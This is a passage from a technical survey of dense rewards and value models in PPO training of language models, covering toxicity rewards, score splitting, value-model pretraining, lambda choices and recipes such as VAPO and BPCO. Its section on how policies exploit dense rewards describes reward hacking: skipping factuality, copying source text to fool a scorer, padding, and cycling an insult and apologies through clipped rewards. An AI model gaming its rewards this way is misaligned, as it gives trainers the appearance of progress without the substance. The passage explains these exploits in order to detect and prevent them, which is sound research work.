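A dense reward provides information about particular sentences or tokens, which a value model would otherwise have to learn. Most experiments on dense rewards used PPO with a value model in every run, so they measure what the rewards add and give only indirect evidence about the value model.

### Sentence rewards for toxicity

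In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared their toxicity rewards, given after every sentence, with a single reward at the end of the text. Both kinds of reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. The policy was GPT-2 large, which wrote at most 48 tokens per prompt. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to lead GPT-2 to write offensive continuations. Both versions used a value model that started from the smallest GPT-2, about a sixth of the policy's size, because GPU memory was limited.

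For each test prompt, the policy generated four continuations. The toxicity column shows the highest of the four Perspective scores, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

| | KL coefficient | λ | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
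| Starting policy | | | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One final score | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity by more than half and barely changed perplexity. Both trained policies had a value model, so the result supports dense rewards but doesn't show that value models help. Perspective supplied the reward and the test score, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would be the same if another classifier or a person scored the text.

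The size of the gap is puzzling because, as shown earlier, PPO with no discount and an accurate value model would compute the same advantages from either reward. Unless the gap is due to chance, it must come from the training settings, a discount, or errors in the value model.

Wu and colleagues searched the same ranges for both rewards but ended up with a KL coefficient three times as large for the single score. They found that a larger coefficient raises toxicity and lowers perplexity, so part of the toxicity gap may come from this difference. But the single-score policy also had higher perplexity, which a smaller coefficient would probably have raised further. Sentence rewards therefore gave a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency, although the toxicity gap at equal KL coefficients is unknown.

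Bootstrapping is a less likely cause. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the final score still has a weight of 62% at the first of 48 tokens, so the single-score policy had enough signal. The paper doesn't report the discount factor. If it was below 1, the two policies were trained on slightly different objectives.

The remaining possible cause, the value model, is probably the main one. To match the sentence rewards, it had to learn to judge the toxicity of unfinished text as Perspective does. Perspective's developers trained it on millions of examples, whereas this small value model learned from one score for each of 200,000 responses. Sentence rewards supplied the classifier's judgement directly. If so, the experiment shows that a good classifier can provide much of the feedback on unfinished text that a weak value model fails to provide.

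Wu and colleagues repeated the search for settings on long answers to questions, where they compared three kinds of dense reward with a single preference score. This time the chosen KL coefficient was higher for the dense rewards (0.3) than for the single score (0.2), but the chosen $\lambda$ was again 0.95 for dense rewards and 0.99 for the single score, the lowest and highest values they tried. A lower $\lambda$ means heavier bootstrapping, which loses less of the signal when rewards arrive soon after the tokens that caused them. The single score might have done better still at $\lambda=1$, which they didn't try.

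### Penalties from a language model's critique

In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) built dense rewards by prompting a language model to mark the toxic words and phrases in each response. Tokens in a marked span received a reward in addition to the final Perspective score. The paper calls the marking model a critic, but it only judges text that the policy has already written and does not predict anything. PPO used a separate value model both with and without the span rewards.

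With GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 marking the spans, average maximum toxicity over 25 continuations fell from 0.218 with ordinary PPO to 0.133. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. When Llama 2 7B marked its own responses, that share fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. In Wu and colleagues' test setting, the method reached a toxicity of 0.050, compared with 0.081 for their sentence rewards.

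As a control, Cao and colleagues gave the span rewards to randomly chosen tokens, keeping the share of rewarded tokens about the same, and learning did not improve. The gain therefore depended on which tokens were rewarded, not just how many.

Even with the control, the gain could have come from either the timing of the penalties or their size. Unlike Wu and colleagues' rewards, span rewards are added to the final score, so they change the goal. The paper's main text gives them a weight of 0.5 in the toxicity task, but its table of settings gives 0.2. If every token in a toxic span received −1 before weighting, as tokens in negative spans did in the paper's sentiment task, a five-token insult would lower the reward by 2.5 or 1.0, depending on the weight. The Perspective score can vary by at most 1. The size of the penalties may be why span rewards alone also beat the final score alone. A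 fairer test of timing would add up the span penalties and apply the total at the last token.

The summarization results show that added rewards can train a model towards a goal other than the final score. In one experiment, the final score was ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Span rewards did not significantly speed up learning as measured by ROUGE-1, but a model of human preferences rated the summaries higher. The span rewards reflected the marking model's standard of quality, which was useful here because ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of summaries. The same effect would be a problem if the goal were to maximize the final score.

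The marking model also uses compute. When Cao and colleagues plotted toxicity against total operations in the Llama 2 experiment, span rewards still did better than PPO with only the final score.

### Splitting one score among the tokens

Other methods keep the total fixed and divide the reward model's score among the tokens. Chan and colleagues use the reward model's attention weights for this, and *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values. Both papers also tested an even split, which contains no information about which tokens mattered.

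The next table shows average rewards from the reward model. Chan and colleagues averaged over training, while *SCAR* reports scores on test prompts after training, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task and paper | One final score | Even split | Split by attention or Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
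| Dialogue, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Positive film reviews, *SCAR* | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, *SCAR* | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, *SCAR* | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The informed splits scored highest in every row, but the even split's effect was inconsistent. In Chan and colleagues' runs, it hurt on film reviews and helped on dialogue. *SCAR* reused their code for both tasks but found the reverse. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue runs, the even split alone produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of that gain required no knowledge of which tokens were good.

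Bootstrapping can explain why an uninformative split sometimes helps. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95, a response has 150 tokens and the value model still predicts zero everywhere. A single final score $R$ reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{149}$, or about 0.05%. With an even split, the first token's advantage is

$$\frac{R}{150}\sum_{k=0}^{149} 0.95^k \approx 0.13R .$$

As with sentence rewards, the early tokens receive a usable signal from the start. Chan and colleagues' tests of length fit this account. When they forced film reviews to be 20 to 30 tokens long, training on a single score was fairly stable, but at 90 tokens and above it often collapsed. Every way of splitting the score across tokens stayed stable, including splitting it evenly. They note that they did not search widely for settings, so a single score might have worked with other settings. The obvious change to try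 is raising $\lambda$ to 1, because the full score then reaches every token without a new reward.

Chan and colleagues also found a much lower value-model loss with attention-based rewards, and they suggest that the value model had become more accurate. Part of the drop probably comes from smaller returns. If a score is split evenly across a response, the return-to-go is half the score at the midpoint and almost zero near the end. The mean squared return over the response falls to a third, so the squared error can fall by about as much without better predictions. Explained variance corrects for this because it divides by the variance of the returns.

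Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share of the score has the same sign as the total. If a helpful answer with a positive score contains one insult, the insult receives a positive share. Shapley values can be negative, which makes them a better fit for toxicity, but they take more compute. On summaries, *SCAR* took 48 GPU-hours per 1,000 training steps when it valued every token and 7 when it valued phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, though each was run only once. The phrase version reached higher rewards than training with a single score in the same GPU time, and the token version fell behind the attention method.

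In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a score too finely can make training less stable, because a preference score for a whole response gives little information about individual words. Their method estimates how much the score depends on each sentence by replacing that sentence with alternatives. It then divides the score among the sentences, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

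They trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Early in training, splitting by sentence alone gave higher rewards than splitting by token alone and moved the model less from its starting point. Token-only splitting was also more likely to become unstable at high learning rates. By the end, the full method had the highest reward, followed by the token, sentence and single-score versions. Distance from the starting model followed the same order, so some of the extra reward may come from more drift.

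With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, responses from the full method won 53% of comparisons against standard RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. Against *SCAR*, they won 48.1%, lost 43.1% and tied 8.8%, a lead of only about 5 points. The sentence shares in *S2T-RLHF*, like attention weights, are always positive fractions of the total, so they suit a general preference score better than a toxicity penalty, where the aim is to punish one sentence without affecting the sentences around it.

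### Dense rewards without a value model

A group baseline can also work with dense rewards, provided that the trainer keeps a separate return-to-go for each sentence or step. DeepSeekMath includes a version of GRPO that does this for mathematics. A process reward model scores each step, and the trainer subtracts the mean $m$ of all the step scores in the group, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and adds up the results from the current step onward:

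$$\hat A_t = \sum_{j:\,e_j\ge t}\frac{q_j-m}{s}.$$

On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this did better than GRPO with one score per solution. Dense rewards can therefore help even without a value model.

Subtracting the mean from every step changes the incentive to write more steps. Process reward models usually give positive scores, which can make padding a solution beneficial. The subtraction removes that benefit, because an extra step of average quality then adds nothing and a worthless one lowers the total. With toxicity rewards, the same subtraction makes padding beneficial. Suppose the average sentence reward in a group is −0.10. A harmless sentence that leaves the toxicity score unchanged then counts as +0.10 before division by $s$. An insult with a reward of −0.55 counts as −0.45, so five harmless sentences after it more than offset it.

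This happens because the amount subtracted depends on how many sentences are still to come, which the current token can influence. That amount is therefore not a valid baseline. The remedy is to sum the raw rewards first and then subtract one average return-to-go for each sentence position.

### Penalties with a local cause

Suppose that the toxicity of a sentence depends mainly on the words in that sentence. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and their returns-to-go from the second sentence are −0.53, −0.10, −0.05 and −0.12. The first of these is the response with the offensive second sentence from the earlier toxicity example. The other three average −0.09, so tokens in its second sentence get an advantage of

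$$-0.53-(-0.09)=-0.44 .$$

The same tokens in the other three responses get about +0.13, +0.20 and +0.11. From the third sentence on, the first response has a return-to-go of +0.02. If the others average −0.03 from there, its third sentence gets +0.05, so the trainer doesn't penalize that sentence for the earlier insult.

This baseline is valid because it depends only on other responses and on which sentence the policy has reached. If another response has already ended, its return-to-go counts as zero. The calculation needs only some bookkeeping, not a second network.

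A value model would add little between sentences, because earlier text barely affects later toxicity and the group average is already close to the true value. It could still help within a sentence, because all the tokens in the second sentence get −0.44, including harmless words after the insult. An accurate value model would predict the penalty as soon as the insult appeared, so the words after it would get an advantage near zero. Scoring shorter spans would have much the same effect, if the classifier is reliable on them.

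### Early choices that make later penalties likely

Now suppose that on some prompt the policy opens in the voice of an angry character 20% of the time. The opening itself is harmless, but responses that start this way later lose an average of 0.50 to toxicity penalties, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The average toxicity reward over all responses is −0.14.

Both kinds of baseline correctly discourage the opening. With $\lambda=1$, its average advantage is −0.36 either way, since −0.50 is 0.36 below the overall average. The baselines differ on later tokens. Suppose that one angry response turns calm and receives a total penalty of only 0.20. The group average comes mostly from calm responses, so the later tokens get an advantage of −0.06. A value model conditioned on the opening predicts −0.50, so the same tokens get +0.30.

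The group baseline isn't biased here. Angry responses that get worse receive even lower advantages, so over many samples the policy still learns that calming down is better, but the signal is noisier. The variance between the two openings is $0.2\times0.8\times0.45^2$, or about 0.032. If the returns after either opening have a variance of 0.04, the variance left at the later tokens is 0.04 with an accurate value model and 0.072 with a group average, plus the group average's sampling error. A value model adds most to a toxicity classifier in this situation, because the classifier's running score stays low until the toxic text has been written.

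Heavy bootstrapping makes the value model essential. A late penalty has little direct effect on the opening, so nearly all of the opening's penalty has to come from the value model's later predictions. If those predictions don't fall in response to the angry voice, the opening is barely penalized.

A trainer can tell which situation applies by sampling several continuations from each of several first sentences and comparing their average returns-to-go, as in the earlier pilot. Similar averages suggest local causes. In single-sentence continuations of 48 tokens, the causes are probably mostly local, while in long conversations and role-play an early choice is more likely to matter.

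### A preference score and penalties on different scales

Many training runs combine a reward model's score for the whole response with penalties on individual tokens. Suppose that for a typical prompt the score has a standard deviation of 3 and the total penalty has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two vary independently, the penalties account for 1% of the variance of the return. A value model trained on the sum can fail to predict the penalties at all and still reach an explained variance of 99%, so the usual check would not reveal this failure.

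Tracking the two rewards separately avoids this. Advantages add up just as rewards do, so the trainer can compute one for each and combine them:

$$\hat A_t=\hat A_t^{\text{preference}}+w\,\hat A_t^{\text{penalty}} .$$

Each part of the reward can have its own baseline. The preference score could use the average of the other responses, and the penalties could use a small value model that predicts only them. A single value model with two outputs also works if the trainer scales the two losses so that the smaller reward still affects training. The parts can also use different values of $\lambda$, with $\lambda=1$ for the preference score and a lower value for penalties that arrive promptly.

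The weight $w$ sets how much preference score the policy should give up to avoid a penalty, so the trainer should choose it deliberately. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation, as GRPO would, changes the effective weight without the trainer choosing to. In this example, it makes a penalty count ten times as much relative to the preference score. If the policy then learns to avoid nearly all toxicity and the standard deviation of the penalties falls from 0.3 to 0.03, each remaining penalty counts another ten times as much. By then, many of the remaining penalties may be the classifier's mistakes.

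### The missing comparison

To learn whether a value model still helps once rewards are dense, an experiment has to vary both things:

| | Value model | No value model |
|---|---|---|
| One final score | PPO at λ = 1 | Average of the other responses' scores |
| Sentence rewards | PPO at λ = 1 on each sentence's return-to-go | Average of the other responses' returns-to-go at the same sentence |

The experiments by Wu, Chan, Chen and both Cao teams compare rewards within the left-hand column, and DeepSeekMath compares them within the right-hand column on a different task. RED, the token-by-token method, comes closest to the full design because its researchers tried it with both PPO and RLOO, though their RLOO runs may have added the token rewards into a single total.

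Wu and colleagues' toxicity task would allow a test with modest compute. Their runs took about 22 hours on two A100 GPUs, so three runs in each of the four cells would take roughly 530 GPU-hours. Every cell should use the same KL coefficient, no discount, and the same number of prompts and responses. If the value model helped with a single score but not with sentence rewards, the classifier's sentence scores would have made it redundant. If it helped equally with both, it would be learning something the classifier's scores don't provide. Repeating the test on longer conversations would show whether early choices change the result, and adding a PPO run at $\lambda=0.95$ would show how much dense rewards merely compensate for bootstrapping.

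### How policies exploit dense rewards

Dense rewards give a policy more scores to exploit, and the padding and early stopping described earlier are only the simplest ways to do so. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, removing the factuality reward made answers shorter and more direct, averaging 78 tokens instead of 102. The share of sentence parts the relevance model approved rose from 52% to 72%, while the share of sentences the factuality model approved fell from 83% to 64%, lower than before training. The policy had learned to answer directly without checking the source material, which would have looked like progress if relevance had been the only measure.

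Errors in the scorer also shape the policy's behaviour. The factuality model was correct about 78% of the time and often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the source instead of copying it. A policy can therefore earn the reward by copying, without learning the facts any better. The language model that marks toxic spans in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* has a related weakness, because it stays fixed during training while its task gets harder as the policy improves and obvious cases disappear.

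Small changes to a sound reward can also make it exploitable. Many PPO implementations clip large rewards for stability. Suppose a trainer clips each sentence-level toxicity reward to between −0.3 and +0.3. An insult that raises the running toxicity score by 0.6 now receives a penalty of only 0.3. If two apologetic sentences then lower the score by 0.3 each, their rewards total 0.6. The score is back where it started, but the policy has gained 0.3 and can repeat the cycle. Without clipping, the rewards for the same three sentences add up to zero.

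A value model does not prevent any of this. An accurate one only helps the policy find the loophole sooner, as it does with penalties per flagged token.

The best safeguard is to judge finished responses with a scorer that wasn't used in training, and to watch their length and number of sentences. It also helps to compare policies at the same distance from the starting model. Chan and colleagues found that attention-based rewards gave a higher score than a single reward at almost every distance, which rules out extra drift as the explanation. But the score came from the reward model used in training, so the policy could still have exploited that model's flaws. Their AlpacaEval test is better evidence against exploitation, because a separate language model compared the responses and preferred those from the policy trained with attention-based rewards 69% of the time.

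## Building and training the value model

How a team trains its value model can determine whether PPO works on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Under ordinary PPO, the policy soon produced shorter responses and scored 5.6% on AIME problems, compared with 35.8% under GRPO. The score rose to 41.9% with VC-PPO, a version of PPO in which they pretrained the value model and used different values of λ for the policy and the value model.

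A month later, an overlapping team at ByteDance published *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which adds five more changes. The team removed one change at a time from the full recipe, using the same base model.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without a length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
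| Without averaging the loss over tokens | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The three largest drops all came from changes to the value model or its use in the advantages. VAPO also beat DAPO, the GRPO variant, which had scored 50 points on the same base model. The value model doesn't account for all of this lead, because VAPO also imitates correct responses and DAPO doesn't. Without that feature, VAPO scored 54.

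Qi and colleagues developed their 2026 recipe, BPCO, on a deliberately easy test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on these problems, so a failure points to the training method rather than the model or the data. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 responses, or more than 1,000 per problem in total.

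In this test, the default PPO recipe's training reward rose and then collapsed, even though λ was 1 and the value model served only as a baseline. PPO's usual clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20%, so a probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 but only from 0.001 to 0.0012. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, which limits the absolute change instead. So when a run with a value model collapses, the value model is not always the cause.

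Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again, because errors in the value model now biased the update. Qi and colleagues used this harder setting to test five changes in order, keeping each one as they added the next: bounded predictions, observed returns as targets, raw advantages, a hidden reference answer and a length-adaptive λ. The one exception was the hidden answer, which they dropped when they tested the length-adaptive λ.

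### Starting weights

A value model can be initialized from a reward model, since both take text as input and output one number. However, the usual reward model is trained to score a response only at its end-of-text token, and Yuan and colleagues found that it gives lower scores at earlier positions, where the response is less complete.

If the value model's predictions rise over the course of a response, most of GAE's residuals are positive regardless of what the policy writes. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages by token position and found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages. They attribute the shrinking responses to this pattern.

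Suppose, for example, that a verifier gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Halfway through a solution, the untrained value model predicts −2, and its prediction then rises by 0.001 per token. If the policy stops at the halfway point with a wrong answer, the end-of-text token gets an advantage of $-1-(-2)=+1$. With λ at 0.95, a token that continues the solution gets only about $0.001/0.05=+0.02$, because the final reward is too far away to add much. Training then favours stopping early with a wrong answer. At λ = 1, continuing to a correct answer would earn +3, so training would favour that over stopping.

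The alternative is to copy the policy and add a new value head with random weights, as Venkatraman and colleagues did. This value model has not learned to score unfinished text low, but its first predictions are arbitrary. In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues avoided this by setting the head's weights to zero and its bias to a constant. The same method would work for a language model. With the bias set to the policy's average reward, the value model starts as an average-reward baseline and improves from there.

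None of these experiments directly compares the two starting points. VAPO started from a reward model and still reached 60, so pretraining can evidently make up for a bad starting point. If a verifier supplies the reward, there may be no reward model to copy, so the policy is the obvious choice. A reward model that has learned to score partial responses would be a better starting point than an ordinary reward model.

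### Pretraining on the starting policy's responses

To pretrain the value model, the trainer freezes the policy, samples and scores its responses, and trains only the value model to predict the scores. The trainer then saves the value model and can reuse it in every run that starts from the same policy. The clearest evidence for pretraining is VAPO's score of 11 without it. The responses in that run collapsed just as they had under ordinary PPO.

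Yuan and colleagues saw the value loss fall quickly at first and then slowly. They think the value model learns the range of the rewards in the fast phase and which tokens make success more likely in the slow one. If so, a trainer who stops at the end of the fast phase would miss most of what distinguishes a value model from an average of the rewards.

Another experiment compared three lengths of pretraining by evaluating the policies after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

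| Pretraining steps | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 |

The value model may have begun to overfit by step 150, but the evidence is thin because GPQA barely changed and AIME has few problems. The evidence that 50 steps were too few is stronger, since both scores rose afterwards. It is safer to set aside some prompts, measure explained variance within those prompts, and stop training when it no longer improves than to train for a fixed number of steps.

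The amount of pretraining varies widely between recipes. VAPO used 50 steps, or about 410,000 responses if each step used a full batch of 8,192. Wei and colleagues used 3,200 responses for mathematics and 16,000 attempts for terminal tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues made 20 updates on at most 2,560 responses. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from pretraining in a small test, though they used 15 iterations of it in later runs.

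Part of the difference probably comes from λ. Venkatraman and colleagues trained at λ = 1, where a poor value model adds noise but doesn't bias the policy's updates. VAPO relies on bootstrapped predictions for most of a response, so bad predictions harm training from the first update. SAO also uses λ below 1 and depends on extensive pretraining. A team that intends to bootstrap heavily should plan for more pretraining than one that uses the value model only as a baseline.

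Pretraining fits the value model to a policy that will soon change. Venkatraman and colleagues propose including responses from several policies in the pretraining data so that the value model adapts more easily, but they haven't tried this with language models.

### Observed returns as targets

Once the policy starts to train, the value model needs new targets. Many PPO implementations build them from the same estimate that they use for the policy:

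$$\text{target}_t = \hat A_t^{\lambda_V} + V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the value model before the update. At $\lambda_V=1$, the $V_{\text{old}}$ terms cancel and the target is the observed return. At any lower $\lambda_V$, the value model partly learns to reproduce its own earlier predictions, and the final reward has very little weight in the targets for early tokens. The table gives $\lambda^d$, the weight left $d$ tokens before the reward.

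| λ | 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 10,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With λ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token solution has almost no direct effect on what the value model learns about the first tokens. That information has to reach them through the model's predictions for later tokens, moving back a few hundred tokens at a time while the policy keeps changing.

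Observed returns are noisier targets, but Yuan and colleagues argue that a value model tolerates this noise well. Its squared-error loss averages over many responses, and because each response gets only one bounded reward, the noise doesn't accumulate as it does in games that give a reward at every step.

In Qi and colleagues' test, switching the value model from bootstrapped targets to observed returns made training more stable and faster. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance, the usual check on a value model, rose almost to 1 because the model was predicting targets made from its own output, yet policy training remained unstable. Explained variance is therefore informative only when the trainer computes it against observed returns.

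### A separate lambda for the policy

The policy's advantages can use a different λ from the value model's targets. VC-PPO keeps $\lambda_V$ at 1 and lowers only the policy's setting:

| Policy λ, with $\lambda_V = 1$ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

These results seem to contradict the chat experiments in *Back to Basics*, where λ = 1 was best, but the value models differed. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs and kept training it on observed returns, so its predictions were good enough to bootstrap from.

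VC-PPO's ablation for separate lambdas scored 29.4, the same as the last row, so it appears to have used λ = 1 for both models. It therefore shows the benefit of lowering the policy's λ but doesn't test the value targets. VAPO's drop from 60 to 33 is better evidence on the targets, because *VAPO* attributes the drop to decay of the reward signal, which happens only if λ is below 1.

Using separate lambdas improves the value model's predictions, but when the policy's λ is below 1, errors in those predictions still bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary value model adds no bias when the two lambdas differ. Their derivation correctly removes the prediction at the current token, which is a baseline, but predictions at later tokens remain in the return.

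VAPO introduced the length-adaptive rule described earlier, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, which leaves the final reward with about 37% of its weight at a distance of $\alpha L$ tokens. In a 10,000-token response, that distance is 500 tokens with VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05 and 4,000 tokens with Qi and colleagues' $\alpha$ of 0.4. With VAPO's $\alpha$, the weight at the first token is only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the advantage estimates for the opening still depend almost entirely on the value model. At $\alpha = 0.05$, any response under 20 tokens would get a negative $\lambda$, and Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in such cases.

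In the 1,460-problem test, the model fitted the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall in this way, but training was slower. The length-adaptive version gave the best compromise.

Setting λ even slightly below 1 can matter. On a set of reasoning puzzles with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight at the first token of the longest responses. The lower setting clearly improved training reward over two seeds. A search over 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss this value. It is easier to choose the weight $w$ that the first token of a response of length $L$ should receive and set $\lambda = w^{1/L}$.

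### Predictions within the reward range

An ordinary value head can output any number, even if every reward is 0 or 1. The average reward must then be between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 3 is wrong. With bootstrapping, this error directly affects the advantages of earlier tokens.

Qi and colleagues pass the head's output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right).$$

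In the small test, the unbounded head often predicted values outside the range, and training was unstable. With the bound, training reward rose almost to 1. On a much larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed training and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Venkatraman and colleagues use a different method. They treat the prediction as a probability of success and train it with a classification loss,

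$$-R\log V-(1-R)\log(1-V),$$

which is also lowest when $V$ equals the expected reward. They saw a small improvement over squared error in early experiments.

The classification loss also corrects confident mistakes faster than squared error with an arctangent, which may matter when the policy changes quickly. Suppose the value model predicts 0.97 for a response that fails. If a sigmoid converts the head's output to a probability, the classification loss has a gradient of 0.97 with respect to that output. With the arctangent and squared error, the gradient is about 0.006, though it would be 0.32 if the prediction were 0.5.

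### Learning rates and update counts

All four teams' reported settings give the value model at least as much opportunity to learn as the policy. VC-PPO, VAPO, BPCO and Wei and colleagues' language-model runs all used a policy learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The value model's learning rate was twice the policy's in VC-PPO and VAPO, 2.5 times in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, 5 times in their terminal tasks, and 10 times in Qi and colleagues' small test. *VAPO* explains that the value model has to keep pace with a changing policy.

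The spread from 2 to 10 suggests that no single ratio is right. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates and either one or two passes through each batch, and settled on one pass. They also froze the value model's full-attention layers during reinforcement learning, as SAO does. A sensible approach is to start at a few times the policy's learning rate and judge each setting by explained variance on responses the value model hasn't trained on.

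A value model can also be trained on old responses more freely than the policy can. Venkatraman and colleagues keep recent responses in a buffer and train the value model on each one up to twice. Training was also stable with more reuse, but two passes were enough to keep their value-training GPUs busy. The buffer discards responses from much older policies because they eventually become misleading.

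The trainer must compute a response's advantages before the value model trains on that response. Otherwise, the prediction may already reflect the response's own reward, which violates the condition for a valid baseline.

### Whether to normalize advantages

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Qi and colleagues object that this keeps updates large when little remains to learn. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 99% of the time and the value model predicts 0.99. A success gets an advantage of +0.01 and a failure gets −0.99. In a batch of such prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalization changes these advantages to about +0.1 and −10. As the policy's success rate approaches 100%, each failure has a larger effect on the update, including failures caused by a faulty answer key.

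They also note that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative. On average this does little harm, because the mean barely depends on any one token and is therefore close to a valid baseline. Subtracting it can even help by removing an error that the value model makes equally on every response.

Dividing also has a practical benefit. It makes the size of the advantages independent of the reward scale, so a learning rate that works for rewards of 0 and 1 is more likely to work for a reward model whose scores range from −14 to 7. Wei and colleagues normalized over the batch in all their PPO runs, including the terminal runs that beat GRPO. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale updates anyway, which weakens both the objection to dividing and the benefit.

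In the small test, removing advantage normalization left training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. The gain was modest on the larger problem set. Qi and colleagues recommend raw advantages as the default. If the rewards are on an unfamiliar scale, a trainer can divide by a constant measured once at the start, which gives a reasonable scale without enlarging the advantages later.

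### Hidden information for the value model

The value model is used only during training, so it can read information that the policy won't have. At λ = 1, this extra information leaves the update unbiased if it meets the condition given earlier, that it is independent of the current token given the text before it. A reference answer, a grading rubric, and a set of hidden tests all meet this condition. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it if the policy sampled them separately. Later compiler feedback on the current response does not. A trainer can also violate the condition less obviously by picking a correct response from the group as the reference solution and then showing it to the value model when scoring that same response.

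When λ is below 1, errors in later value predictions bias the update even if the input meets the condition. The hidden text must come before the response in the value model's input, because an ordinary language model processes each token using only the text before it.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested such inputs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym is a mixture of generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the policy predicts a program's output from its input, or an input that would produce a given output. In Sudoku, the policy fills in one cell per turn. Every run used λ = 1, so the hidden information could help only by reducing noise.

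| Task | Hidden input | Responses per prompt | Seeds | Ordinary value model against group mean | Privileged value model against group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Answer | 1 | 2 | No group | No group |
| Reasoning Gym | Answer | 8 | 2 | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | Three other responses and their rewards | 4 | 3 | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku | Solved grid | 4 | 3 | Worse | Better |

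The privileged value model beat the ordinary one in all four settings, with the largest margin in Sudoku. The CodeIO result is useful for tasks that have no reference answer, because any trainer who samples responses in groups already has the other responses.

These scores are rewards on the training tasks, so they don't measure how well the policies generalize. The comparison with the group mean matches the number of responses but not the compute, because each run with a value model used two more eight-GPU machines than the corresponding run without one.

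Other results are mixed. When Qi and colleagues trained on the set of 40,300 problems, showing the value model the reference answer sped up training and raised AIME scores. Showing it official solutions, which were available for only 7,300 of the problems, helped a little. With 1,460 problems, showing it the answer sped up training, but AIME accuracy peaked sooner and then fell, probably because the policy overfitted sooner. In the mathematics runs by Wei and colleagues described earlier, giving the value model hidden information made little difference to the finished policies.

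Hidden information therefore seems most valuable when a partial response is hard to judge without it, as in Sudoku. Using it requires little more than a longer input, so it is worth trying wherever the information exists. When the prompt set is small, the trainer should choose the final checkpoint by its performance on held-out problems.

### BPCO on larger models and with rubric rewards

Qi and colleagues then compared the full recipe with two alternatives, using the same number of responses per iteration. The first was Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The second trained a value model on observed returns and used a length-adaptive λ, but it left the value predictions unbounded and normalized the advantages. All three used DPPO to limit policy updates, and the two with a value model took one response per prompt.

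| Starting policy and task | BPCO against the older value-model recipe | BPCO against Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model, 40,300 mathematics problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | Better | About equal |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts with rubrics | Faster, slightly higher final reward | Faster, similar final reward |

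On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older recipe stopped improving on AIME 2025 within the first 100 steps. It differed from BPCO only in its unbounded predictions and normalized advantages, so those two details can evidently determine whether a value model helps at this scale.

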